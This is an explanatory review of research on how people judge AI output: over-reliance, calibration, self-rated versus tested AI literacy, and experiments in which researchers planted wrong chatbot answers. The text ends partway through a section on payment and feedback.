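# Critical judgement about AI systems: how people develop it, and what institutions need in order to oversee AI

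## Using AI, judging its output and overseeing it: what each means

Critical judgement about artificial intelligence (AI) is the ability and readiness to tell good AI output from bad and to act on the difference. The output may be a paragraph from a chatbot such as ChatGPT, a mark on a scan where a program has detected a possible tumour, or a score that a welfare office uses to decide which family to look at first. Wrong output often looks just like correct output, and psychologists, educators and computer scientists study how people cope with this. It also concerns governments, because schools, hospitals and public agencies now use such systems to make decisions and somebody has to answer for the results.

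People often speak of "AI skills" as if they were one thing. At least three abilities hide behind the phrase.

### Three abilities

AI fluency is skill and ease in getting useful results from AI tools. A fluent user states the goal clearly, writes a good instruction (a prompt) and refines the answer over several turns. Practice seems to help. Anthropic (2026), which develops the chatbot Claude, reported in its March Economic Index that more experienced users were more likely to get successful responses.

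Critical judgement means assessing an AI system's outputs one at a time, for example by asking whether a citation is real or a dose is right. It usually takes some knowledge of the subject, or at least of how to check.

Human oversight means that people monitor an AI system and can detect its failures and intervene to prevent harm. European Union law calls for it in high-stakes uses. Overseers look at the system in use, across hundreds or thousands of decisions. They need records of what the system recommended and what happened afterwards, and the authority to stop the system. Most of them work for a deployer, which is an organisation that uses an AI system in its work. The provider is the organisation that develops the system or puts it on the market.

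A person can have any one of these abilities without the other two. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, mention lawyers who filed a court brief with six citations to nonexistent cases. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, had invented them. The lawyers could use the tool to produce legal text but did not notice that part of it was made up.

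A pharmacist who has never used a chatbot, and would write it a poor prompt, can still immediately spot a tenfold overdose in a chatbot's answer that a customer shows her. But she doesn't know how often the chatbot makes that mistake. A hospital manager who can't read a scan or work the program that reads them can still compare the program's results with later biopsies, see that it misses more tumours in younger patients, and suspend it for that group.

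There is some evidence that in ordinary use, too, people can direct a tool more carefully without checking its output more carefully. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. In about one in eight, Claude produced output such as code, a document or an interactive tool. Users in those conversations clarified their goal more often than other users (by 14.7 percentage points) and specified a format more often (by 14.5 points), but they checked facts less often (by 3.7 points) and asked Claude to explain its reasoning less often (by 3.1 points). The last two differences are small, and some users may have tested the code or shown the document to a colleague outside the chat, where Anthropic could not see it. Anthropic also counts checking as part of fluency, so its definition is broader than the one above.

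People who build tests and questionnaires make a similar distinction. In *Beyond AI Literacy*, Verí (2026) reviewed 24 publications on measuring competent AI use and sorted their content into four domains: knowledge and use, checking claims, reliance, and control of AI agents (systems that carry out actions with software tools as well as producing text). Verí did the sorting without a second coder. A person may know a great deal about AI and still rely on it poorly, so Verí warns against treating the four domains as a single scale. Verí found no validated individual test that covers the whole job of controlling an agent, from limiting what it can access to confirming independently that it did what it reported. An employer can test what its staff know about AI far more easily than whether they can supervise it.

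### Three reviewers and a hundred outputs

A person judging AI output can make two kinds of mistake. Over-reliance means accepting wrong output, and its rate is the share of wrong outputs that the person accepts. Under-reliance means rejecting correct output, and its rate is the share of correct outputs that the person rejects. Both terms describe behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude that people do not always act on. For example, someone short of time may follow a system she does not much trust.

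Discrimination here means how much more often a person rejects wrong outputs than right ones. It is close to what *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes as the core of "appropriate reliance", which is telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting accordingly.

Suppose an AI system produces 100 outputs, 20 wrong and 80 right. Reviewer A accepts everything. Reviewer B rejects 15 of the wrong outputs and 8 of the right ones. Reviewer C rejects 15 of the wrong outputs and 60 of the right ones.

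| Reviewer | Wrong outputs rejected | Right outputs rejected | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 of 20 (0%) | 0 of 80 (0%) | 100% | 0% | 0 points |
| B | 15 of 20 (75%) | 8 of 80 (10%) | 25% | 10% | 65 points |
| C | 15 of 20 (75%) | 60 of 80 (75%) | 25% | 75% | 0 points |

B's discrimination is 75 minus 10, or 65 percentage points. C's is 75 minus 75, or zero, the same as A's. C looks vigilant and catches as many errors as B, but would do equally well by rejecting three in four outputs at random.

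Reviewer A accepts all 100 outputs, 20 of which are wrong. C accepts 25, of which 5 are wrong. In both cases one in five accepted outputs is wrong, which is the AI system's own error rate, so C's suspicion has not made the accepted outputs any more reliable. B accepts 77 outputs, of which 5 are wrong, or about one in fifteen. Counting both correct acceptances and correct rejections, B makes 87 correct verdicts, A makes 80 and C makes 35.

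Distrust, then, is not the same as critical judgement. B and C have the same over-reliance rate, so readers cannot distinguish them in a study that reports only that rate. The override rate, the share of a system's recommendations that reviewers change, is also inadequate on its own. If every rejection counts as a change, it is 0% for A, 23% for B and 75% for C. A manager who took a high override rate as proof of careful review would mistake C for the most careful reviewer.

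Real people sometimes err by trusting AI too little. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfake videos and predicting rearrest. In cases where a person's first answer differed from the AI's, people kept their own answer 80% of the time when the AI was wrong, but also 66% of the time when it was right, a discrimination of only 14 points. In these data, people resembled C more than A.

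Berger and colleagues borrow a distinction from signal detection theory between the ability to tell right advice from wrong and "response bias", the general tendency to accept or reject advice whatever its quality. A and C differ only in response bias. A warning that AI makes mistakes may shift a person's bias without changing their ability to judge advice. The figures come mostly from either-or decisions with an AI that was right 77% of the time, so people who read several pages of fluent chatbot prose may behave differently.

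Researchers also count reliance in different ways. In the three-reviewer example, every output counts. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) and *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) count only cases in which the person and the AI start from different answers, as Berger and colleagues do for the figures above. They leave out the other cases because nobody can tell whether a person who agreed with the AI from the start relied on it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the same reason. A doctor who independently makes the same mistake as the program counts as over-reliant by the first method and is excluded by the second. Percentages from two studies are therefore comparable only if both counted reliance in the same way.

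### Confidence, and why people accept wrong answers

Calibration is the match between how confident a person is and how often they are right. Someone who says "90% sure" about ten answers should get about nine of them right. Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026), in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, use the related term "calibrated trust" to mean that a person's confidence in a system matches what the system can do.

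Good calibration does not guarantee good discrimination. Reviewer A could accept all 100 outputs, say "I am 80% sure of this one" each time, and be perfectly calibrated, since 80 are right, without having picked out a single error. Knowing how often a system fails is useful, especially for overseers, but it is not enough to identify the wrong answers.

Metacognition is monitoring and steering one's own thinking, including knowing when one does not know something. A reviewer uses it when they notice that they can't tell whether an answer is right, and then look it up or ask someone. A reviewer who doesn't notice this may never check the answer, even if they have the knowledge and means to do so.

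Two habits help explain why people skip the check. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of searching for evidence oneself. Cognitive offloading is handing a mental task to a tool instead of doing it oneself. Offloading can be harmless, as it is for most people who use a calculator for long division. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that this comparison does not carry over to language models. A calculator is highly reliable and replaces one narrow skill. Language models are not yet reliably correct, and people hand them writing, reasoning and judgement, the same abilities they would need to catch the model's mistakes. The argument alone does not establish how much skill people lose this way, which is an empirical question.

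### Saying you understand AI, and showing it

AI literacy is knowledge of how AI systems work, what they can do and where they fail. Researchers measure it either by asking people to rate themselves or by testing them, and readers of surveys and training reports need to know which method a study used.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, gave 288 serving and trainee teachers in Taiwan both self-report and test questions. One self-report item reads "I am skilled in using AI applications to help me complete daily tasks", and teachers rate their agreement from 1 to 5. One test item lists four classroom tasks about a video game and asks which best suits a chatbot set to a high "temperature", a setting that makes answers more varied. The correct answer is brainstorming new character designs, rather than, for example, listing the characters' existing abilities.

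Teachers' self-ratings barely agreed with their test scores, although both measures covered concepts, use, evaluation and ethics. The correlations ran from .07 to .24, and even at .24, differences in self-rating account for only about 6% of the differences in test scores. Some 43 teachers rated themselves high throughout but scored lower on the test, while another 59 rated themselves low but scored near the average.

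Markus, Carolus and Wienrich (2025), in *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy*, found even less agreement between test scores and self-ratings among 514 German-speaking adults. Scores on their 51-question test correlated at .58 with questions from other AI knowledge tests, but at only .04 with self-ratings. The researchers expected this because earlier research on knowledge of other subjects had often found the same. Self-ratings capture a "feeling of knowing". A person needs some knowledge of AI to judge how much she lacks, and someone who has never heard that chatbots invent sources will not rate herself lower for not knowing it.

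Verí pooled three such correlations, including the one from Markus and colleagues, and arrived at .055, with a 95% interval from −.047 to .156. But all three studies come from one research programme and use versions of the same self-rating questionnaire. The largest accounts for 77% of the weight in the pooled estimate, and its reported correlation and p-value are inconsistent with each other. *The Pedagogy of AI Mistakes* (2026) reports a negative correlation, −.39, in a student sample so small that chance could easily have produced it. The exact size of the relation remains uncertain, but nothing in these studies supports using a self-rating in place of a test.

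Some questionnaires are still useful. Verí describes one by Lau and colleagues that asks about habits, such as whether people verify what an AI tells them. People who scored higher on it judged claims more accurately in a fact-checking task with a GPT-based assistant. Asking people what they do may work better than asking how good they are. Knowledge tests also have limits. In *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025), a test built on realistic scenarios sometimes better predicted performance on applied tasks, while a more knowledge-based test better predicted how well people explained their choices in their own words. A high test score is evidence of knowledge, but researchers have to observe people directly to find out whether they will question a wrong answer when they are busy.

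### The questions, and why the evidence comes as cases

Are people who are fluent with AI also better able to question it? Which conditions in education and at work build that ability? What must decision-makers know and be able to do to oversee systems they cannot fully examine themselves?

No single body of research answers these questions. Raees and Papangelis started from 729 search results and found only 22 peer-reviewed studies that measured appropriate reliance on AI by what people did. The studies defined it in three different ways, and 20 of the 22 recruited novices. Attempts to improve reliance helped in seven studies, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six. An average across such different studies would mean little, so it is more useful to examine who took part in each one, what they had to judge and how the researchers measured the results. Experiments are more limited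 as a source of evidence on oversight, because nobody can assign a faulty welfare system to one country and a sound one to another. Much of that evidence comes from public inquiries, laws and audits.

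## Logic problems solved with ChatGPT, and whether skilled users judge better

In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025) tested how accurately people judge their own results after working with ChatGPT, and whether those who rate their knowledge of AI highly are more accurate. The participants solved logic problems from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), which American law schools use to select students. The journal *Computers in Human Behavior* published a later version of the paper online in October 2025, in a volume dated 2026.

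### Twenty problems with ChatGPT alongside

Each of the 20 problems gave a short argument and a list of possible answers. In one, the argument was that people can fool a lie detector, and the task was to pick what the author was implying. The problems required no knowledge of law.

Participants lived in the United States and signed up through Prolific, a website that recruits people for research. They saw each problem on the left of the screen and ChatGPT on the right, with a button for copying the problem. For each one, they had to send ChatGPT at least one prompt, then choose an answer and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. At the end, they estimated how many of the 20 problems they had solved correctly.

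In the first study, 246 people solved 12.98 problems on average but thought they had solved 16.50. Nobody scored above 16, so the average estimate was higher than anyone's actual score.

ChatGPT on its own averaged 13.65 over 100 runs, slightly more than the people using it. Someone who copied its answer every time could expect to do a little better than the average participant, much as Reviewer A did better than C by accepting everything. When Fernandes and colleagues asked participants how they had used the chatbot, 59% described relying on it heavily, typically by pasting in the question and taking the reply. Another 22% said they used it to check answers they had worked out themselves.

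According to Aalto University's press release, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, most users rarely prompted ChatGPT more than once per question. The first study's logs contain 11,944 prompts, or about 2.4 per problem, so some people must have prompted much more often. But about three-quarters of the logged prompts mostly repeated the problem's text.

The model was a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is now old. If it had solved 17 of the 20 problems, the same estimates would have been about right, but nobody would have been any better at spotting a wrong answer.

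### The comparison with people who had no AI

The first study had no group working without AI, so Fernandes and colleagues compared their participants with 3,543 people who had solved the same problems for a 2021 study by Jansen and colleagues. Those people averaged 9.45, and the ChatGPT users scored about three and a half points higher.

Jansen and colleagues recruited the historical comparison group separately and years earlier. The final question was also worded differently, because the ChatGPT users estimated how many problems they had solved "using the AI". Any of these differences could affect how people rate themselves, which weakens the comparison.

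In the second study, Fernandes and colleagues therefore recruited their own comparison group. They also promised extra money for an accurate estimate, in case people in the first study hadn't bothered to keep track. They analysed data from 452 of the 500 recruits.

| Group | People | Problems solved | Estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, with ChatGPT | 246 | 12.98 | 16.50 | 3.52 |
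| Study 2, with ChatGPT | 245 | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.82 |
| Study 2, without AI | 207 | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.91 |

People with AI still scored higher than people without it (13.31 versus 9.71), but both groups overestimated themselves by the same amount. The older group had given a good estimate of how many problems people solve without AI, but a poor one of how much they overestimate themselves.

Others have read the research as evidence that AI inflates self-assessment. In *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, a review of work on AI and self-knowledge, Koch (2026) writes that the gap between real and imagined performance widens with AI assistance. The comparison with the 2021 group suggests the same, but the second study, which is the better test, does not.

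The ChatGPT users did look worse in one way, because their estimates allowed for a smaller share of their errors. They got about 6.7 problems wrong and thought they had got 2.9 wrong, which is 43% of the actual number. People without AI got 10.3 wrong and thought they had got 6.4 wrong, which is 62%. Both groups overestimated their scores by about the same number of points, but the ChatGPT users had made fewer errors, so the errors they missed were a larger share of their total.

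Fernandes and colleagues recruited 250 people for each group, then excluded 43 from the group without AI and 5 from the ChatGPT group, mostly for finishing too quickly. If the people who rushed were also guessing, excluding them raised the average score of the group without AI, and the true gain from ChatGPT may be somewhat larger than the study measured.

### Weak and strong performers

Psychologists have often found that the weakest performers overestimate themselves the most, a pattern known as the Dunning-Kruger effect. Fernandes and colleagues used a statistical model to see whether it survives when people work with AI. The model gives each person a skill level θ. The person's expected share of correct answers is Φ(θ), where Φ is a function that converts any skill level into a share between 0 and 1. The share that the person *believes* to be correct is

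Φ((θ + b) / σ)

Here b is the bias of the whole group, and a positive b means people overrate themselves. The noise term σ measures how little people know about their own skill. If σ is 1, the bias raises everyone's self-assessment equally. If σ is larger, self-assessments bunch towards the middle, so weak performers overrate themselves most, which is the Dunning-Kruger pattern.

In the second study, σ was 1.53 without AI and 1.13 with ChatGPT, and the researchers could not distinguish the ChatGPT value from 1. The first study showed a similar contrast. The researchers concluded that the effect disappears when people use AI.

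That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because ChatGPT pushed most people towards the same score. In the first study, 136 of the 246 people solved 14, 15 or 16 problems, which left little difference in performance for self-assessments to reflect. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that AI may have made people "equally skilled yet unaware" of how they had done. The lowest-scoring group in the first study still overestimated its score by 4.5 points, compared with 1.7 for the highest-scoring group.

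### Self-rated AI literacy

After the problems, ChatGPT users filled in a questionnaire called SNAIL, the "Scale for the assessment of non-experts' AI literacy". On its 31 items, people rate their own technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical application of AI, but are not tested on these skills.

People who rated their technical understanding higher tended to overestimate their score more. The correlation was .21 in the first study and .20 in the second, so differences in self-rated understanding account for about 4% of the differences in overestimation. Critical appraisal correlated weakly with overestimation in the second study (.14), but in the first study the correlation could not be distinguished from chance. Practical application, the part of the questionnaire closest to AI fluency, was not clearly related to overestimation in either study. None of the three ratings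 was clearly related to how many problems people solved.

The correlation does not establish that AI literacy causes overconfidence, although Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, said in Aalto University's press release that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". Both measures involve self-ratings, and people who tend to think well of themselves will rate their knowledge of AI and their test performance generously, whether or not the first influences the second. Participants also rated their literacy after the task, so those who believed they had done well may have felt more expert as a result. Fernandes and colleagues did not give the questionnaire to the group without AI, so the study cannot show whether the same kind of person overestimates just as much without ChatGPT.

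They acknowledge that self-reported literacy is a weakness, and it is a serious one, since earlier research that Markus and colleagues summarise often found little or no relation between what people think they know about AI and what they do know. The studies show that people who consider themselves technically knowledgeable about AI are slightly worse at estimating their own results, but they provide little evidence about people who really are knowledgeable.

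Estimating one's total score is also different from telling a right answer from a wrong one, which the confidence ratings come closer to measuring. In the second study, ChatGPT users gave an average confidence of 86 when their answer was right and 83 when it was wrong. The researchers summarised this kind of difference as how often a person was more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one, when one of each is compared. A score of .50 is no better than chance, and 1 means the person was always more confident in the right answer. ChatGPT users averaged .62 and people without AI .61, so on this measure ChatGPT neither helped nor hurt.

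Higher self-rated technical understanding correlated with a lower figure in the second study (−.21), but there was no clear correlation in the first. Fernandes and colleagues did not report how often people accepted wrong answers from ChatGPT, so their work gives no over-reliance rate.

### What users type to Claude

Logs of ordinary use show people's behaviour directly, but only what they type. In the January 2026 conversations behind Anthropic's AI Fluency Index, people who had Claude produce a document or a program checked facts less often and were 5.2 percentage points less likely to point out missing context.

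In the same data, however, users who built on earlier replies instead of simply taking the first one were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning as users who did not, and four times as likely to notice missing context. Users iterated in this way in 86% of the conversations. If iterating is a mark of fluency, more fluent users seem to question Claude's reasoning more often.

Conversation length may explain part of this. Anthropic recorded whether each behaviour occurred at least once in a conversation, so someone who writes ten messages has more chances to question something than someone who writes two. Asking Claude to explain a doubtful claim also builds on its last reply, so the two behaviours overlap.

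Iteration was also 9.7 points more common in conversations where Claude produced a document or program, although questioning was rarer. So people can keep refining a result without examining its substance. Anthropic suggests that they may question less because a polished result looks finished, or because factual accuracy matters less in tasks such as designing a screen layout.

These correlations are between behaviours within a conversation, so they don't compare skilled people with unskilled ones. The same person may question Claude closely about a medical symptom, then accept a spreadsheet from it without checking it. Anthropic also points out that its users probably lean towards early adopters, and that it could observe only 11 of the 24 behaviours in its definition of fluency.

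Anthropic's later publication *Getting good at Claude* addresses the question of experience more directly. It draws on more than 50,000 conversations, including ones from Claude Code and Claude Cowork, two products in which Claude carries out tasks such as editing files. People who had used Claude for longer gave examples more often and were clearer about the tone they wanted. Anthropic says such skills appear to grow with time and exposure. Discernment, Anthropic's term for the habit of evaluating what Claude produces, did not grow with time as a user or come from knowing the product's features.

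If this is right, it is the most direct evidence that practice builds fluency without building judgement. But it is hard to assess, because the publication is a training guide that gives no figures for these trends and does not explain how Anthropic calculated them. Anthropic is also writing about its own product, for organisations it wants as customers. This could make the claim more or less credible, since a company has little reason to advertise that long-standing users are no more likely to question its product, but the guide goes on to recommend a curriculum and link to the company's free courses.

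Anthropic acknowledges that users may look over Claude's work without typing anything, but says this catches only visible errors, and that a report can read well and still cite the wrong source. It concludes that people must be deliberately taught discernment. Researchers have tested this idea in schools in Estonia and France.

### Students who use AI often

Surveys of students can include people who don't appear in Anthropic's logs. In *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) surveyed 299 STEM students at five North American universities between April and June 2025. The students rated how much they trusted generative AI, how routinely they used it, and three habits in their coursework: reflecting on their own understanding, wanting to know why something works, and thinking critically.

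Students who used AI more reported weaker thinking habits. The correlation with AI use was −.66 for reflection, −.41 for critical thinking and −.21 for the wish to understand, where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one. Students who enjoyed technology and felt confident with computers, whom one would expect to be fluent with AI, used it more, and that heavier use was in turn linked to weaker habits. The relation was much the same whether students had more or less experience with AI, so experience did not seem to protect them.

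All of this is self-reported and comes from one survey at one point in time. Choudhuri and colleagues often write as though AI use weakens the habits, but they acknowledge that they can report only associations. Students who never much liked reflecting may find AI more useful. Several of the printed confidence intervals also don't contain their own estimates, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution. More importantly, none of the habits is checking AI output, so a student could put little thought into her coursework and still notice that ChatGPT had made up a reference.

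Das, Thompson and Bego (2026), in *Incoming Engineering Students' GenAI Literacy*, tested 212 new engineering students at the University of Louisville in the first week of classes in autumn 2025. The students answered 11 multiple-choice questions about generative AI and then rated their own skills. One question asked what to do with an AI summary of a research paper; the correct answer was to compare it with the original. Test scores and self-ratings had almost no correlation (.07).

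The researchers had expected students with more AI experience to rate themselves higher and to score higher on the test. The more experienced half did rate themselves higher, at .68 against .60 on a scale from 0 to 1, but they got 55% of the test correct, against 60% for the less experienced half.

The difference is about half a question out of 11, and the test is weak. Das and colleagues started with 20 questions and discarded 9 because the answers to them barely correlated. The remaining 11 had a reliability of .53 out of a possible 1, compared with .80 for the full version of the test they came from. One of the 11 may also penalise experience. The answer marked correct is that generative AI is unlikely to summarise the latest financial news accurately, because its data stop at a certain date. A regular user of a chatbot that searches the web could reasonably disagree.

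The "experienced" students were also not necessarily heavy users. Of the 101 in that group, 59 said only that they had used AI on purpose "more than a few times", and just 9 chose one of the top two levels. The survey gives good reason to doubt that confidence in using AI reflects knowledge of it, but much less reason to think that experience makes people know less.

### Confidence in AI and confidence in oneself

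For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who do knowledge work, such as writing or analysis, and collected 936 examples of how they used generative AI on the job. According to Koch's summary, workers who trusted the AI's abilities more reported putting less effort into critical thinking, while those who were more confident in their own abilities reported evaluating and steering its output more actively.

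These too are correlations between self-reports, and someone may make little effort to check because the task is easy. But the distinction between the two kinds of confidence is useful, because "skilled user" can mean someone familiar with the tool or someone who knows the subject.

Pitts, Rani and colleagues (2025), in *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education*, studied the second kind of skill by observing what people did. Fifty undergraduates worked through 14 Python programming problems, each with a chatbot recommendation they could follow or disregard. The researchers had written the recommendations in advance; 8 were sound and 6 contained deliberate errors, such as a missing parenthesis.

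Pitts and colleagues had students rate their own programming knowledge and AI literacy. Students who rated their programming knowledge higher made more correct decisions about whether to follow the advice (a correlation of .37) and were less likely to reject good advice (−.44). Neither programming knowledge nor AI literacy was significantly related to over-reliance.

So the more knowledgeable students did better largely because they recognised more of the right answers. That counts as better judgement, since discrimination depends on accepting right answers as well as rejecting wrong ones. But the result doesn't settle whether knowing the subject protects people from wrong advice. With only 50 students, a correlation has to reach about .28 to be significant, so a real but moderate relation could easily have gone undetected.

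The same students were partly aware that they relied on the chatbot too readily. Those who said so afterwards had followed more bad advice (.36). Students who trusted the chatbot more afterwards (.44) or were more satisfied with it (.35) had also followed more bad advice, so a user's satisfaction is a poor sign that the advice was good.

Koch describes an experiment with 249 participants by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), *Knowing About Knowing*, in which people who overestimated their own competence tended to reject AI advice that they should have accepted. Overconfidence may therefore lead people to accept too little when they overrate their own ability, and too much when they overrate the AI's contribution.

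### How far the measures explain the disagreement

Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found that people with lower AI literacy are more receptive to AI. This is compatible with the finding that people who rate their literacy highly are more overconfident, because being receptive to AI means wanting to use it. A person can be eager to use a chatbot and still be careful with its answers. The finding about receptiveness also fits quite well with the Louisville survey, in which the students who had used AI more knew slightly less about it.

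The other studies differ just as much in what they count as skill and as judgement.

| Source | Skill or attitude | Judgement or knowledge | Result | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fernandes and colleagues | Self-rated AI literacy | Accuracy in estimating one's own score | Slightly worse with technical understanding, no clear relation with practical application | Correlational, literacy self-reported |
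| Anthropic, AI Fluency Index | Iterating, or having Claude make a finished product | Questions typed to Claude | More with iteration, fewer with finished products | Correlational, company's own product |
| Anthropic, training guide | Time as a user | Questions typed to Claude | No growth | Correlational, company's own product, no figures |
| Choudhuri and colleagues | Routine AI use | Thinking habits in coursework | Weaker habits | Correlational, self-reported |
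| Das and colleagues | AI experience | Test of AI knowledge | Slightly lower scores | Correlational, experience self-reported |
| Lee and colleagues | Trust in AI, confidence in oneself | Effort put into critical thinking | Less with trust, more with self-confidence | Correlational, self-reported |
| Pitts and colleagues | Self-rated programming knowledge | Following or rejecting advice | Better decisions | Correlational, knowledge self-reported |

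These differences explain much of the disagreement. Most of the discouraging results concern self-rated literacy or frequent use, neither of which measures how well a person works with AI. The most encouraging result about people's decisions concerns knowledge of the subject, which a skilled user of AI may not have.

Differences in measurement do not explain every result. Anthropic counted the same behaviours in the same way throughout its January data and still found that users questioned Claude more in conversations where they iterated and less in those that produced a document or program. The task, or how finished the result looks, seems to explain this difference. In Anthropic's later data, the skills of directing Claude and evaluating its output also developed differently over time, although Anthropic observed both through the same logs.

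On this evidence, it would be unwise to assume that people who get good results from AI will also notice when it is wrong. There is no good evidence that being fluent with AI makes people *worse* at noticing, because the correlations suggesting this are small or based on self-reports. Knowing the subject seems more likely to help, but the only support for that here is a pilot study of 50 students who rated their own knowledge.

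None of these researchers tested people's skill at working with an AI system and then measured how often the same people rejected its wrong answers and how often they rejected its right ones. Such a study would directly test whether skilled users judge better. The researchers would need to know in advance which answers were wrong, and the surest way is to insert the errors themselves.

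## Experiments with deliberately wrong AI advice

When researchers supply wrong answers, they can count exactly how often people accept them. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, did this in five experiments with 3,132 people, who could also decline to answer. Declining is a simple sign of metacognition, because people who know they have no idea should decline.

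### Six questions about films

The questions were about small visual details, such as the colour the team wears in *Bend It Like Beckham* or the vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. The researchers counted "I don't know", a blank or random typing as declining to answer, but they counted a hesitant guess such as "green?" as an answer.

Some participants had no AI. Others could get an answer from a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, whose name they never saw. Marcoccia and colleagues chose details too minor for people to have written much about them online, so that the model would tend to make something up. They wanted wrong advice because when the AI is right, nobody can tell whether a person who follows it has stopped thinking or has made a good decision.

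In the first experiment, the model answered live and failed to respond to about one request in ten. From the repeat (1b in the table) onward, the researchers stored three of its answers to each question and showed one at random. In experiments 2 to 4, they paid some participants for accuracy. In experiment 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically.

| Experiment | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
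|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | not reported | not reported |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | not reported | not reported |
| 2, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, paid | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, paid | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

With AI available, people almost stopped saying "I don't know", even when they hadn't asked the AI for its answer. Across the unpaid groups of the last three experiments, correct answers fell from 27.5% without AI to 9.2% with it. Since the people with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, some of them must have given up answers they would have got right on their own.

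Only experiment 2 measured confidence. Without AI or payment, people rated their confidence at 30 out of 100 on average and got 28% right, so as a group they were well calibrated. With AI, they rated it at 76 and got 10% right.

Two of the 18 stored replies contain an answer that the researchers' list accepts as correct. One gives a white uniform for the football team, and the other gives a green turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Someone who copied every reply could therefore expect to get about 11% right, close to what the unpaid participants with AI achieved.

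### Ten cents for a right answer

Paid participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that payment would make people decline more often, and that access to AI would weaken this effect. AI did not clearly weaken the effect in any of the three experiments, but the effect was small to begin with. Among people with AI, payment raised the share of declined questions by at most 6 percentage points and the share of correct answers by 5 to 7 points. Paid participants also requested the AI's answer slightly less often than unpaid ones, on 4.9 of the six questions compared with 5.4 in experiment 2, and on 4.5 compared with 5.3 in experiment 3.

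Under this payment rule, declining a question costs nothing, and answering is worthwhile only for someone with a better than even chance of being right. In experiment 3, paid participants with AI got 16% of the questions right and 76% wrong, which works out to a loss of 36 cents over the six questions, against a base payment of 30 pence. Those without AI lost about 3 cents.

But the paid participants with AI in experiment 2 rated their confidence at 74 on average. If they thought they had roughly a three in four chance of being right, answering was sensible. Their mistake was overestimating how reliable the answers were, and payment gave them a reason to be careful but no information about reliability.

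The sums were tiny, and larger ones might have a larger effect. The researchers also didn't record whether anyone looked up the answers elsewhere, so they can't say how people came to reject the AI's answer.

### Wrong answers to puzzles

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used puzzles that people can solve by thinking, unlike questions about film details, which depend on memory. They adapted seven from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. In the best-known puzzle from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, though the answer that first comes to mind is 10.

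Shaw and Nave ran three experiments, with 1,372 people in all. Participants could consult GPT-4o as much as they liked while solving puzzles. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time. About half its answers were wrong.

In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with it solved 71.0% of the puzzles for which it gave the right answer and 31.5% of those for which it gave the wrong one. These figures include puzzles on which they didn't consult it. They consulted it on just over half the puzzles, and then followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones, so they rejected wrong answers only 13 percentage points more often than right ones. They were also more confident than people without the chatbot (77 against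 65), although its answers were wrong half the time.

Shaw and Nave call it "cognitive surrender" when a person adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They use "cognitive offloading" only for cases in which the person keeps thinking. Across the three experiments, people followed 73.2% of the wrong answers they received, and Shaw and Nave count every such case as surrender.

That figure records what people answered, though, which is weak evidence of how much they thought. The chatbot's wrong answer was the one many people think of first, so some of those who "followed" it may have reached it themselves. The fall in accuracy is a better measure of the harm. Accuracy fell by 14 percentage points across all puzzles with wrong advice, but people consulted the chatbot on only 53% of those. If accuracy didn't change on the puzzles where they didn't consult it, it fell by about 27 points on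 the puzzles where they did. So in roughly a quarter of the cases where people consulted the chatbot, wrong advice led them to miss a puzzle they would otherwise have got right. In most of the other cases, they would probably have got the puzzle wrong anyway.

The two researchers also propose that AI is a "System 3" in human thinking, alongside intuition and deliberation, and Wharton Executive Education (2026) has presented the theory to managers. But counting how many AI answers people accept cannot show whether they are thinking in a new way or just trusting a source that is usually good.

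### Payment with feedback, and personal traits

In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave gave one group 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and told them after every puzzle whether they had got it right.

| Group | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment or feedback | 20.0% | 12.4% | 7.6 points |
| Payment and feedback | 42.3% | 7.8% | 34.5 points |

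The people who received payment and feedback rejected more wrong answers and fewer right ones, so their judgement improved. But they still followed 58% of the wrong answers.

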